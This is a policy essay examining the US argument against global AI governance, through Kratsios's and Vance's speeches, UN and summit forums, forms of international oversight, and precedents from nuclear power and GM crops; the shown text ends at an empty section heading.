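# The "technological freedom" argument against global AI governance, and whether talk of existential risk distracts from development

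## What global AI governance means and where it is discussed

Governments disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) needs international oversight, and about how much. One camp, led by the United States since 2025, wants to leave decisions to nations and markets. Its members argue that international bodies create bureaucracy, slow innovation and delay poorer countries' access to tools they could already be using. The other camp includes the UN Secretary-General, China and most of the governments that spoke when the UN took up the question in September 2025. Its members argue that the dangers of AI cross borders, and that a country with no AI industry of its own needs a forum where it can help write the rules. Both camps say their approach serves the interests of poorer countries.

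Poorer countries have little AI technology and little say in how it is governed. Thibault Camelli and Joris de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, cite figures from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications technology, showing that more than 150 countries have no AI computing hub and that American and Chinese companies operate over 90 percent of the data centers that other organizations use for AI work. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts the UN convened in 2023, examined seven prominent AI initiatives from outside the UN. All seven members of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, had joined every initiative, while 118 countries had joined none, including 48 of the 54 in the UN's African group.

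"Technological freedom" is a label for the American camp's position, not a quotation. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, gave the fullest version of the case in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), where he talked of "national self-determination" and sovereignty. The word "freedom" does appear in a criticism of the industry by the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, who complains in Gizmodo's *A 'Handful of Men' Have 'Almost Unlimited Power' Over AI* that the owners of AI companies "talk about freedom". Some people outside government share the American position. The Internet Governance Project, a research group that studies internet policy, is just as scornful of global AI governance in *So much for global governance of AI* (2025), which traces the effort to "the AI panic of 2023".

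### Five forms of governance

Global AI governance means any international arrangement for AI, and these arrangements differ enormously in what they can make a government or a company do. Ranking them by how much they can compel makes the charge of "centralized control" much easier to judge.

The weakest form of governance is shared scientific assessment. Experts from many countries review the research and report what they find, but nobody has to act on it. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). AI has two, and one is the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. In the UN Security Council debate transcribed in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), Bengio said that more than 100 independent experts work on the report, with a mandate from 30 countries, the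 EU, the UN and the OECD (an organization of mostly rich economies). The other is the UN's own Scientific Panel, which has 40 members. Its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), requires its annual report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

Dialogue requires slightly more of governments, because they have to attend and explain themselves. Camelli and de Mooij describe the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance as a non-negotiating format in which participants compare practices and draft no treaties. Dialogue can also involve only two countries. The event page for Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) describes the two governments moving ahead in November 2026 with formal talks on AI and an emergency channel for reporting incidents.

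With voluntary standards, governments or companies promise to behave in a certain way, and the only penalty for breaking the promise is embarrassment. Examples include the OECD's 2019 AI principles and much technical work. By mid-2024 the main international standards bodies had adopted 117 standards related to AI, but the Advisory Body found that they shared no agreed definition of basic terms such as "safety" or "fairness". AI companies made the most ambitious promises at the Seoul summit in 2024. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, says that each company promised to assess its models' risks, define a level of risk it considered intolerable, and neither develop nor release a model that it could not keep below that level. Several of the companies have still not published the safety frameworks they promised.

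Binding rules impose legal duties on those who accept them. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with more member states than the EU, produced an AI treaty in 2024 that binds only the states that ratify it. The EU's AI Act is also binding, but regional. In the Security Council debate, Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a legally binding ban within a year on lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human control.

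The last option is an agency that can inspect or license. The usual example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors visit nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons. AI has no equivalent. In New Delhi in February 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called for a body like the IAEA, IAPS reports. His company first proposed the idea in 2023. The UN's advisers were more cautious. They recommended a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for standards and a small office in the UN Secretariat, and raised an international AI agency only as a question in their closing reflections. The United States does not license AI models at home either. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes an executive order of June 2026 under which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access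 to a model before release. The order includes an explicit statement that it does not create mandatory licensing.

Kratsios told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejects all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. "Control" fairly describes an inspectorate, and arguably a treaty with enforcement, but it fits poorly for a report that is not allowed to prescribe anything or a two-day meeting that is not allowed to negotiate. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes the present UN approach as well short of control, since it creates no supranational regulator and cannot bind the United States or China.

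Skeptics can reasonably reply that the weak forms lead to the strong ones. The Advisory Body wanted the panel and the dialogue to relate to each other as the IPCC does to the UN climate conference, which negotiates treaties. Camelli and de Mooij go further and want the Dialogue to work toward a "Roadmap", a single framework with annexes that governments would negotiate and implement. But adopting the strong forms would be a future decision, which governments would have to take separately and which any of them could refuse to join. Skeptics therefore need to argue that governments would be unable to stop before reaching that point. The Dialogue does not look hard to stop, since it has no new money from the UN's regular budget and its mandate currently covers only one more meeting.

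The United States has also been more open to cooperation than its rhetoric suggests. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that the first Trump administration endorsed the OECD principles in 2019. CSIS nevertheless interpreted Kratsios's 2025 speech as expressing doubt about voluntary compacts as well as UN rules. Five months later the United States endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit, and Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) takes this as a sign that Washington may accept voluntary, nonbinding cooperation. If that is right, the United States draws the line somewhere between voluntary standards and binding rules, and "we totally reject global governance" overstates its position.

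### The forums

The best-known forum is a series of summits that host governments organize outside the UN. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park on November 1–2, 2023, and South Korea hosted the second in Seoul on May 21, 2024 (ITU, *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, 2025). Paris hosted the third in February 2025. The fourth, in New Delhi on February 16–21, 2026, was the first in a developing country and drew delegates from over 100 countries. As the summits' name changed from "safety" to "action" to "impact", their priorities changed too. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* describes a clear move toward innovation and the promotion of national AI champions. Geneva will host the next summit in 2027.

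The General Assembly, where every UN member has a vote, created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue together in August 2025. Neither body may address military AI. The Panel published its preliminary report in early summer 2026, in time for the first Dialogue in Geneva on July 6–7. The second will be in New York in May 2027.

The Security Council, which has 15 members and is responsible for international peace and security, discusses military AI. It held a high-level open debate on AI on September 24, 2025. Unlike the other forums, the Council can pass resolutions that bind every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto them, so it could hardly impose controls on either country.

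The G20, a group of large rich and emerging economies, adopted nonbinding "human-centered" AI principles in 2019. China has since set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, and the United States has set up Pax Silica. Both groups compete for partners more than they deliberate.

### What the words mean

Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. With AI, people usually mean the scenario Bengio described to the Security Council, in which systems more capable than humans might "operate irreversibly outside of anyone's control, putting humanity as a whole at risk". He asked governments to plan for this even if the probability is small.

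Catastrophic risk is the wider class of very large harms, whether or not humanity survives them. It includes a terrorist building a biological weapon with a model's help, a cyberattack that takes down a country's hospitals and power grid, and a loss of control over AI that people eventually reverse. *From AI to 'killer robots'*, published by UNRIC, the UN's information center for Western Europe, reports the Scientific Panel's warning of "catastrophic harm" from AI, whether caused by malicious people or by the technology itself. Arguing that human extinction is far-fetched does not answer that warning, because it covers harms short of extinction. Diplomats often blur catastrophic and existential risk. The United Nations' press summary of the Security Council debate, *'Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It', Cautions Secretary-General*, reports that speakers called the misuse or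 weaponization of AI a possible "existential threat to humanity", although most of the misuse they described would fall well short of that.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the systems included change from year to year. The American executive order of June 2026 also covers "frontier models", but officials designate them through a classified process.

Development priorities are the things poorer countries most often ask of AI policy: computing power, electricity, finance, skills, and uses in health, farming and education. Disagreement is mainly over who should supply these things and on what terms, rather than over the list itself. Iraq, speaking at the UN for the G77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, asked for help with infrastructure, technical capacity and skills. Kratsios himself named finance and technical skill when describing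 what holds developing countries back.

### Three claims that travel together

In his New Delhi speech, Kratsios said that focusing AI policy on "safety and speculative risks" holds back competition, entrenches incumbents and "isolates developing countries". His statement combines the complaints that oversight does harm, that the fear behind it has no proper basis, and that the burden falls on poorer countries. Any one of these could be true while the other two are false.

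Whether global oversight is harmful should be judged by the record of institutions that have overseen other technologies. The answer also depends on the form oversight takes. A licensing agency could plausibly protect big companies from small rivals, because big companies can afford the paperwork, but a scientific report is much less likely to do so.

CSIS reports that Kratsios called existential risk an "ideological fixation" in the Security Council. This is a claim about evidence and motive. Even if some worried people are ideologues, the danger could still be real, and accepting that it is real would not commit anyone to governing AI through the UN. The Trump administration's dealings with Beijing illustrate the second point. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), concern about catastrophic risks to humanity put AI at the top of the agenda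 for the two presidents' meeting. A government can take the danger seriously enough to raise it with its main rival and still oppose a role for international bodies.

The last claim, that fear crowds out development, is about agendas and budgets. It holds only if attention to risk comes at the expense of development. Even then, the obvious remedy is more money and time for development, which is not an argument against oversight itself. Some governments want both. Sierra Leone's foreign minister asked the Security Council for investment in AI skills and a global governance framework in the same speech. But the two do compete for priority to some extent. Brookings reports that in the consultations for the Global Dialogue, governments ranked capacity-building first, while nearly every other group of participants ranked safety first. The General Assembly had put both on the Dialogue's list of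 topics. The declaration from the New Delhi summit, whose theme was development, did not mention frontier AI or its risks.

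## The American speech in New Delhi, February 2026

Kratsios gave the speech on Friday, February 20, 2026, as head of the American delegation. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that delegates were still waiting for a leaders' statement on how to handle the technology. Much of what Kratsios said was a sales pitch for American chips and models. The rest was an argument about who should govern AI, which he made in pieces spread through the speech. In order, the steps are roughly these:

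1. Preoccupation with risk gives officials an excuse for bureaucratic management and centralization.
2. Central control raises the danger that someone will use AI for tyranny.
3. A focus on safety and speculative risks weakens competition, protects the companies already ahead and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy.
4. Good governance serves the particular needs of particular people, and those needs differ from country to country.
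5. International efforts are either purely symbolic or cost a country its self-determination.
6. So governance must be local, and governments should reject global governance of AI.

Kratsios drew the word "local" from the fourth premise alone, which is the easiest to accept. A health ministry in Kenya knows better than any committee in Geneva which diseases its clinics treat and which languages its nurses speak. This supports leaving many decisions to national governments, but not all. To justify leaving them all, he has to use the other premises to show that governance above the national level does harm or achieves nothing. The first three can't show this, because they apply equally to national regulators, which can also obsess over risk, multiply paperwork and protect big companies. The case against *global* governance in particular therefore depends mostly on the fifth premise.

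He was also vague about which fears he meant. The "risk-focused obsessions" he named were climate and equity, which are not what most people mean by AI safety, and he grouped everything else under "speculative risks". Equity was an odd target for that audience. The Indian government presented the summit's declaration as a call to share AI's benefits equitably across humanity, according to The National's *New global AI declaration* (2026).

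### How the administration built the argument

Vance (2025) made the economic half of the case first. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, he told delegates on February 11, 2025, that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He argued that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents" and could kill the industry just as it was taking off. But he also asked for "international regulatory regimes" that would foster AI rather than strangle it, and most of his complaints were about Europe.

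Vance also warned that the United States would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. That warning is hard to reconcile with the later emphasis on sovereignty, because a government that regulates an American company inside its borders is governing AI locally.

Vance's closing remarks at the Paris AI Summit contained an early version of the claim that worrying about risk is a distraction. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025), a sympathetic commentary, quotes him conceding that safety concerns do not all "go out the window". He added that focus matters and should now be on opportunity (*Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit*, 2025). This argument treats attention as limited, which is a milder position than treating the risks as imaginary.

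In its AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, the White House complained that too many efforts by the UN, the OECD, the G7, the G20, the ITU and ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names, promoted burdensome regulation or vague "codes of conduct" with a cultural agenda. It also complained that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. These details come from AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy of the plan in a database of AI laws and policies.

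Yet the administration still wanted international AI governance, but with different content. The plan directs the State and Commerce Departments to use America's position in diplomatic and standard-setting bodies, rather than leave them, to argue for "international AI governance approaches" that promote innovation and reflect American values. Tech Policy Press' *The US aims to win the AI race* calls the administration's attitude to such bodies "dubious and often inconsistent", and the plan supports that description.

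Kratsios made most of the political half of the case at the Security Council on September 24, 2025, speaking straight after a Chinese vice minister who had backed a central role for the UN. Vance had worried about startups and grad students, whereas Kratsios warned that overregulation encourages centralization and increases the danger of people using AI for "tyranny and conquest", according to the United Nations transcript. He listed "so-called existential risk" with social equity and "climate catastrophism" as ideological fixations. But in the same statement he said that improper use of AI could erode deterrence, destabilize international relations and strengthen systems of political control.

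Neither Vance in Paris nor Kratsios at the Security Council mentioned developing countries. Kratsios first did so in New Delhi, where he also introduced the claim that governance must be local and the choice between symbolism and lost self-determination. The point about poorer countries is therefore the newest part of the argument, and he first made it to the audience it was meant to persuade. That doesn't make it wrong, but he offered little evidence for it then or earlier.

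### Central control and tyranny

Kratsios never explained how central control leads to tyranny, but one way is easy to imagine. To enforce a rule about powerful AI, an authority has to know who is training which models on which computers, and it needs the power to stop them. A repressive government could use the same knowledge and power against dissidents or business rivals. The Action Plan's complaint about surveillance standards is the closest the administration has come to an example. Governments that want to watch their citizens have an interest in making surveillance equipment look normal, and an international standard would help them do that.

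Local governance is a poor defense against this, however. People who live under a tyrannical government have most to fear from that government, and leaving AI entirely to national authorities lets it use AI as it likes. An international agreement might at least give outsiders grounds to object, though a bad enough one might also help the government justify its conduct. The effect depends on the agreement's terms, so the premise is a better argument for careful drafting than for having no agreement.

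Power over AI can also become centralized without any regulator. Kratsios said that the four largest American AI companies plan to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026, and that more than three quarters of the billion people who use the leading American platforms live outside the United States. He meant these figures as evidence of success, but to a government with no AI industry they look like dependence on a few foreign companies.

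Several ministers had made this point at the Security Council debate before Kratsios spoke. Sierra Leone's foreign minister said that the world needs a global framework because a few countries and private companies hold "such immense power over the rest of the world". Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism", and Pakistan's defense minister said that AI must not become a tool of coercion or technological monopoly (United Nations). Vance had also warned, in Paris, against letting "massive players" dominate AI and use it to censor people. Both sides agree that concentrated power is dangerous, but they disagree about whether governments acting together would reduce it or add to it. Kratsios considered only the second possibility.

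### Compliance costs and large firms

The claim that safety rules protect incumbents has the best economic logic in the case. Many of the costs of obeying a rule grow little with the size of the firm. Suppose a safety rule requires a team of lawyers and engineers who cost $2 million a year. A company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.02 percent of it on compliance, while a startup with revenue of $4 million would spend half. Startups like it might close, sell themselves to the large company or never open. The large company would then have fewer competitors, so it might even lobby for the rule.

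Vance used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, as his example. He said, without giving figures, that small firms face a choice between "endless legal compliance costs" and the risk of massive fines, and that some have blocked European users instead. He also told governments to be suspicious when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, and to consider whether it would benefit the public or the company. This is good advice, but a rule that benefits the company can also benefit the public. A large drug company may like expensive clinical trials because they keep small rivals out, but patients still need the trials.

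The standard reply is that lawmakers can exempt small firms by applying a rule only above some threshold of revenue, users or computing power used in training. If the aim is to prevent catastrophic misuse of the most capable models, the threshold can be very high, because few companies can afford to train such models. The American executive order of June 2026 takes this approach by covering only frontier models. Neither Vance nor Kratsios discussed exemptions.

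Firms may avoid growing past a threshold. A limit set in computing power goes out of date when developers learn to get the same capability from less of it. A small company that is exempt from the rule can still face higher prices or a delayed release if it builds its product on a large company's model. Thresholds still weaken the incumbents argument a good deal, but they don't remove it, and how much is left depends on the rule.

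The argument about incumbents also weakens the claim that governance must be local. If every country writes its own rules, a company that sells in thirty countries may have to pay the fixed cost of compliance thirty times. A large company can manage this, but a startup in Nairobi or Dhaka that wants to sell abroad probably can't. Foreign suppliers would also have a reason to skip small, poor markets where the legal work costs more than the sales would bring in, much as some firms blocked users in Europe. Light international standards would cut these costs, but heavy ones would be worse than differing national rules, because a company could not escape them by going elsewhere. Small firms could therefore be hurt both by strict global rules and by many different national ones, but Kratsios mentioned only the global rules.

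Kratsios did give one concrete example of a rule that held a developing country back: the previous American administration's "diffusion framework", which restricted AI exports and, in his words, put partners such as India in "a supposed second tier". President Trump repealed it. The example supports the claim that policy made in the name of security can isolate developing countries. But the United States adopted the framework on its own, not through an international body, and India had no vote on it.

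### What holds adoption back

Kratsios called adoption "the critical bottleneck". He said the two main obstacles in the United States are a lack of public trust and a lack of regulatory certainty and clarity, and that other developed countries have similar problems. Developing countries, he said, also lack finance and technical skill.

None of these four obstacles is global governance, and good governance would help with at least two of them. Kratsios himself called policy frameworks that safeguard the public interest "necessary" to earn trust, and said that the administration wants a national framework that protects children, workers and intellectual property. He also wanted clear rules for particular sectors and uses, so that companies know what to expect. In the Action Plan, the administration had similarly blamed slow adoption in fields such as healthcare partly on complicated regulation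 and partly on "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards" (AGORA). These points count against bad regulation but not against regulation as such, and they have no particular bearing on whether some of the rules should be international.

Algeria's foreign minister gave the Security Council a more detailed account of the obstacles in Africa. Internet coverage on the continent is 38 percent, compared with a world average above 68 percent. Africa has 18 percent of the world's people but 1 percent of its capacity to store and process data. Only 10 of the African Union's 55 members have adopted the necessary regulations on information technology (United Nations). He saw too little regulation as the problem in most of the continent. His main priorities were investment in infrastructure and skills, followed by more legislation.

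Finance seems to be the obstacle that international institutions can most obviously help with. Even the American package relied on one, since Kratsios listed a new World Bank fund among the sources of money for countries that import American AI. The UN Secretary-General called at the same summit for a $3 billion Global Fund for AI, which would pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries. Aishwarya Narayanan and Danish describe the proposal in *Leading Global Artificial Intelligence Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026), a policy brief for the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries. The fund would not close the gap, since four American companies plan to spend $700 billion in a year, but it is hard to see how it would slow anyone down.

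Kratsios's claim is most defensible as a prediction. Global rules could make adoption harder in future, for instance by adding another layer of requirements that nobody can interpret, and a government might reasonably want to prevent that. But the claim cannot explain why developing countries are behind now. After the Security Council debate, Nonzero, a newsletter critical of the administration, wrote in *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* that effective global AI governance could hardly be further from reality. Binding global rules barely exist, so poor countries would face the same shortages of electricity, money and engineers even if the UN had never discussed AI.

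### The host's version of development first

India's government agreed with Kratsios that development should come first and also wanted more international cooperation. Prime Minister Narendra Modi said in *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026* (PMIndia, 2026) that AI should have "the open sky" while people keep command of it, as drivers do when a GPS suggests a route. He wanted to "democratize" AI so that it would empower people, especially in the Global South (developing countries).

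Modi did not treat safety as competing with these aims. According to the official account, PMIndia's *PM's remarks in Leaders' Plenary Session during the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he asked for the Global South's priorities to be at the center of AI governance and suggested a trusted global framework for data, "glass box" safety rules that outsiders can inspect, and human values built into AI systems. He also called for watermarks on AI-generated content and more attention to child safety, and urged governments to develop AI as a "global common good" (PMIndia, *PM shares the glimpses of inauguration of AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026).

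Some of these ideas are vague, and India would presumably resist any version that limited its own choices. Still, no country can build a global data framework alone, so Modi's agenda needs the kind of cooperation that Kratsios had told governments they could do without. The two men also understood independence differently. NBC News' *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* quotes Kratsios as saying, "Every country will want to chart their own AI destiny." He recommended doing so by adopting the best available technology, by which he meant American technology. In the same story, Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change said India was the country most confidently rejecting the idea of AI as a race between the United States and China.

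The South Centre brief by Narayanan and Danish starts from a complaint Kratsios could have made, that the many high-level events on AI have produced a global framework marginalizing the priorities of many developing countries. But they blame this on fragmentation, with too many forums holding overlapping discussions and promoting rules that sometimes contradict each other. They propose connecting the summits to the UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue. Kratsios had singled out the Global Dialogue as a forum with a "general atmosphere of fear". If these discussions do leave out developing countries' priorities, one can respond by leaving or by taking over the agenda, and India had just shown that a host, at least, could do the second.

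The summit's modest declaration (Embassy of India, Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi*, 2026) covers seven subjects: access to AI resources, economic growth, secure and trusted AI, science, social empowerment, skills, and energy efficiency. On nearly every subject, the signatories "take note" of a voluntary initiative, such as a charter on spreading access to AI, a collection of successful uses that other countries can copy, or the Trusted AI Commons, which gathers technical tools, benchmarks and good practices for safety. They promise no money, set no deadlines and create no institution. They mention respect for national sovereignty near the beginning and never mention the UN.

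The best-supported number of signatories is 91, made up of 89 countries and two international organizations. News reports gave different numbers, mostly because some counted on different days and some mixed countries with organizations. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gave 88 for the launch on February 21, which matches The National's count of 86 countries and two organizations. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined by February 24, bringing the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The embassy's list has 89 names: 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. It includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica or Guatemala, so it was probably compiled between those two announcements. The South Centre brief's figure of "92 countries"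 as of March most likely includes the two organizations, and reflects either one late signatory or a slightly different count.

The United States and China are on every version of the list. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) notes that the United States had declined to join the Paris summit statement a year earlier.

### Symbolism, surrender and the space between

The American signature makes the fifth premise difficult to defend. Kratsios told governments on Friday that putting their own people first does not mean joining efforts that are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". On Saturday the organizers announced that the United States had signed the declaration. If the declaration is purely symbolic, the United States evidently thinks symbolic efforts are sometimes worth joining. If it has some practical value, an international effort can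 be useful without requiring any country to sacrifice its self-determination.

Most listeners would have heard his sentence as a choice between two bad options, because it came after a flat rejection of global governance and he gave no example of an international effort that was neither symbolic nor a threat to countries' independence. On a more generous reading, he may have meant only that countries should avoid efforts that are symbolic or that take away their independence, and left room for others.

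The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* praised the earlier version of his speech, the Security Council statement, for telling the UN that it would not dictate American AI policy, although nobody at the UN had the power to do so.

Kratsios's speech came too late to talk the other governments down to voluntary language. A revised draft dated February 10, in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), already contains the words "voluntary and non-binding" and is almost identical to the final text. American negotiators may have pushed for that language earlier. Fortune reported that the week disappointed some people who had hoped for a real shift in global AI governance, and they too might fairly have called the declaration symbolic.

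Other arrangements have more substance but are still voluntary. AI companies that made commitments at New Delhi on usage data and on testing their models in more languages are supposed to report their progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima process, a reporting framework that the G7 started and the OECD now runs (South Centre). Brookings notes that the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, still convenes an international network of similar institutes. Governments can use shared tests of what a model can do even if they never agree on what to ban. Kratsios's own list of new programs included one to develop open, industry-led standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Such standards are useful only if companies in many countries adopt them.

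The Action Plan goes further on biosecurity. It warns that AI could help people make dangerous pathogens, and it wants laboratories that receive federal money to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. It says that as these safeguards mature, it will be "essential to work with allies and partners to ensure international ..." (AGORA). The reasoning is sound, because screening in one country achieves little if an attacker can order from another. But the administration is then arguing for international governance of a catastrophic risk, even though it says it totally rejects global governance.

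A government that signs even a binding treaty gives up some freedom of action in return for other governments' promises, and it can refuse if the exchange looks bad, so the treaty is not simply a "sacrifice" of self-determination. The word fits better where a country has little choice. Poorer countries have reason to worry about this, since powerful states often write the rules and then make it hard to stay outside. But powerful states can do that without any international body. In the Action Plan, the administration asks allies to copy American export controls on sensitive technology and not to "backfill" by selling what American companies may not. It recommends secondary tariffs on allies that backfill anyway.

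## Nuclear power, modified crops and aviation as precedents

Nobody can yet observe how global AI rules would affect poorer countries, so both sides argue from earlier technologies. In New Delhi, Kratsios warned against letting AI repeat the history of nuclear power, which for decades was "a foundation for a future of abundance, abandoned and left unrealized". According to the United Nations transcript, Guterres had told the Security Council that countries had met such challenges before, "from nuclear arms control to aviation safety", by agreeing on rules and building institutions. Neither man went into detail, and neither mentioned genetically modified crops, which provide more evidence about poorer countries than nuclear power or aviation does.

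### Nuclear power and nuclear weapons

Fear and regulation helped to stall nuclear power in several rich countries, but individual countries made most of the decisions. Each country licenses its own reactors. The IAEA cannot approve or forbid a power station, and its safety standards for reactors are mostly advisory. The governments that founded the agency in 1957 wanted it to spread nuclear power as well as police it.

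The United States, France, South Korea and China all belong to the International Atomic Energy Agency, yet their nuclear industries have developed very differently. American utilities almost stopped ordering reactors in the late 1970s and canceled many they had already ordered. France built enough to supply most of its electricity, South Korea kept building for decades, and China is now building more than any other country. Oversight that all four countries share can't explain the difference.

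Domestic causes explain more of it. American regulators changed safety requirements while plants were under construction, especially after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and builders had to redo work while paying high interest on their loans. Demand for electricity also grew more slowly than utilities had forecast. The French state utility, by contrast, ordered many copies of a few designs. Public fear probably mattered most in Germany, which decided after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan to close all its reactors and shut the last one in 2023. All of this was local governance, which Kratsios recommends for AI.

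He could have found better examples in international finance and trade. The World Bank refused for decades to pay for reactors and dropped the policy only in 2025. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, exporting countries formed a group to restrict nuclear sales, and India struggled to buy foreign reactors and fuel until the group made an exception for it in 2008. In return, India put its civilian reactors under IAEA inspection, so international inspection helped a developing country regain access to the market.

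Guterres's example concerns weapons, where the record is decent but incomplete. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, and in return they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology. Nine countries have the bomb today, far fewer than could build one. In the same Security Council debate, Bengio drew the lesson from this that any agreement on AI has to be verifiable, because countries may not trust each other. He said researchers are still working on the software and hardware that would make verification possible. AI inspectors have no measurement as simple as weighing uranium is for nuclear inspectors.

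### What bans on modified crops cost

Genetically modified (GM) crops are plants to which scientists have given new genes. Nearly all those on sale resist insects, tolerate a weedkiller or do both. "Bt" crops, for instance, carry bacterial genes that make them poisonous to the larvae of certain insects. These traits are most valuable where pests are common and farmers can't afford other ways to control them. That usually means warm, poor countries, many of which banned the crops.

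*National and global impacts of genetically modified crops* (Hansen and Wingender, 2022) gives the best estimate of what the bans cost. It uses data on 60 crops in 120 countries from 1986 to 2019, and compares the change in yields after a country approved a GM crop with the change in countries that had not approved it and in crops that had no GM variety. This separates the effect of the GM seed from good weather, better farm policy or a worldwide improvement in one crop. Ten years after approval, average yields of the approved crops were about 40 percent higher than they would otherwise have been. Hansen and Wingender used these results to calculate that the bans cost the world about $69 billion of output in 2019, while GM crops added $39 billion where farmers could grow them. The bans hurt sub-Saharan Africa most.

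The $69 billion is the value of the missing crops, but a bigger harvest does not raise incomes by the same amount. It lowers prices, which helps people who buy food and hurts people who sell it. *The General Equilibrium Effect of Genetically Modified Crops and Trade Policies* (Barbosa, Han and colleagues, 2025) models how prices, wages and trade adjust. In low-income countries, GM technology raised potential maize yields by 53 to 67 percent, but farmers' wages rose by only 0.01 percent and consumption of farm goods by 0.59 percent. These results are preliminary, and the team thinks they understate the benefits because the model leaves out animal feed, a large use of crops, and covers only the GM varieties already on sale. Even so, the gap between yields and wages is a good reason not to treat a lost harvest as an equal loss of development.

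At the high end, Giddings, Atkinson and Wu (2016) of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, estimated that low- and lower-middle-income countries could lose up to $1.5 trillion through 2050, and blamed campaigns that began mainly in Europe.

But poorer countries as a group have not missed out on GM crops. ISAAA, an organization that promotes these crops, reports in *Developing Nations Drive Global GM Crop Growth* (2026) that 26 developing countries planted 57 percent of the world's GM crop area in 2024. In earlier figures, Brazil, Argentina and India accounted for most of the developing countries' share, so the combined figure hides how little the poorest countries grow.

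### The Cartagena Protocol and European import rules

The Cartagena Protocol, adopted in 2000, is a UN treaty on living modified organisms. An exporter must get the importing country's consent before the first shipment of a product such as GM seed for planting. The importing government bases its decision on a risk assessment, but it may refuse if the science is uncertain. Grain for food or animal feed goes through a lighter procedure. The treaty does not require any bans, and Brazil and India both belong to it.

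The trouble came from how governments applied the Protocol. *Foregone benefits of important food crop improvements in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Wesseler, Smart and colleagues, 2017) covers Benin, Kenya, Niger, Nigeria and Uganda, which all signed it in 2000. The five governments took it to mean that they needed a national biosafety law before they could approve a GM crop, although Article 11 exempts countries without one. Uganda refused field trials of Bt cotton and maize partly because it had no biosafety policy. The paper cites the political scientist Robert Paarlberg, author of *Starved for Science*, who argues that African politicians often put off a decision by drafting such a law.

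The Philippines based its system on the same treaty but got a different result. Its regulators approved Bt maize in 2002, and farmers planted 709,000 hectares of GM maize in 2024, according to ISAAA (2026). *The Future of Food and Law II* (ISAAA, 2026) reports that official reviews now take 35 to 40 working days, though a speaker at the same event put the whole safety assessment at 10 to 14 years. The Protocol therefore allows both quick and slow decisions.

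European import rules affected poorer countries less directly. The EU must approve each GM variety before anyone can sell it there as food or feed, and most such products need a label. A country that grows GM maize may therefore worry about losing European customers, even for its other crops. Hansen and Wingender report that Mexico allowed GM soybeans in 2012 but immediately reversed the decision because honey producers feared for their sales to Europe. They also cite Paarlberg's finding that many African governments ban GM crops out of concern for exports to Europe.

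Exporters don't need special permission to sell GM cotton fiber abroad, because people don't eat it. Hansen and Wingender calculate that without bans the world would have produced 13 percent more cotton in 2019 but 28 percent more maize, and they attribute the difference between the two crops to regulation. Yet the fear of losing European sales seems to have done more damage than losing them would have. Biofortified's *Developing countries would not gain if they imposed bans* (2010) summarizes an economic model of Asia and sub-Saharan Africa in which the EU's restrictions reduced the gains from GM crops only very slightly, while countries that kept bans to protect their access to Europe lost far more than they gained.

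Foreign rules can therefore slow adoption in a poor country that had no say in them, which is an important point in Kratsios's favor. But the EU made these rules for its own market, and any large market could do the same for AI without a global agreement. International law worked against the EU when the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had unduly delayed its approvals.

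### Counting the years of delay in Africa

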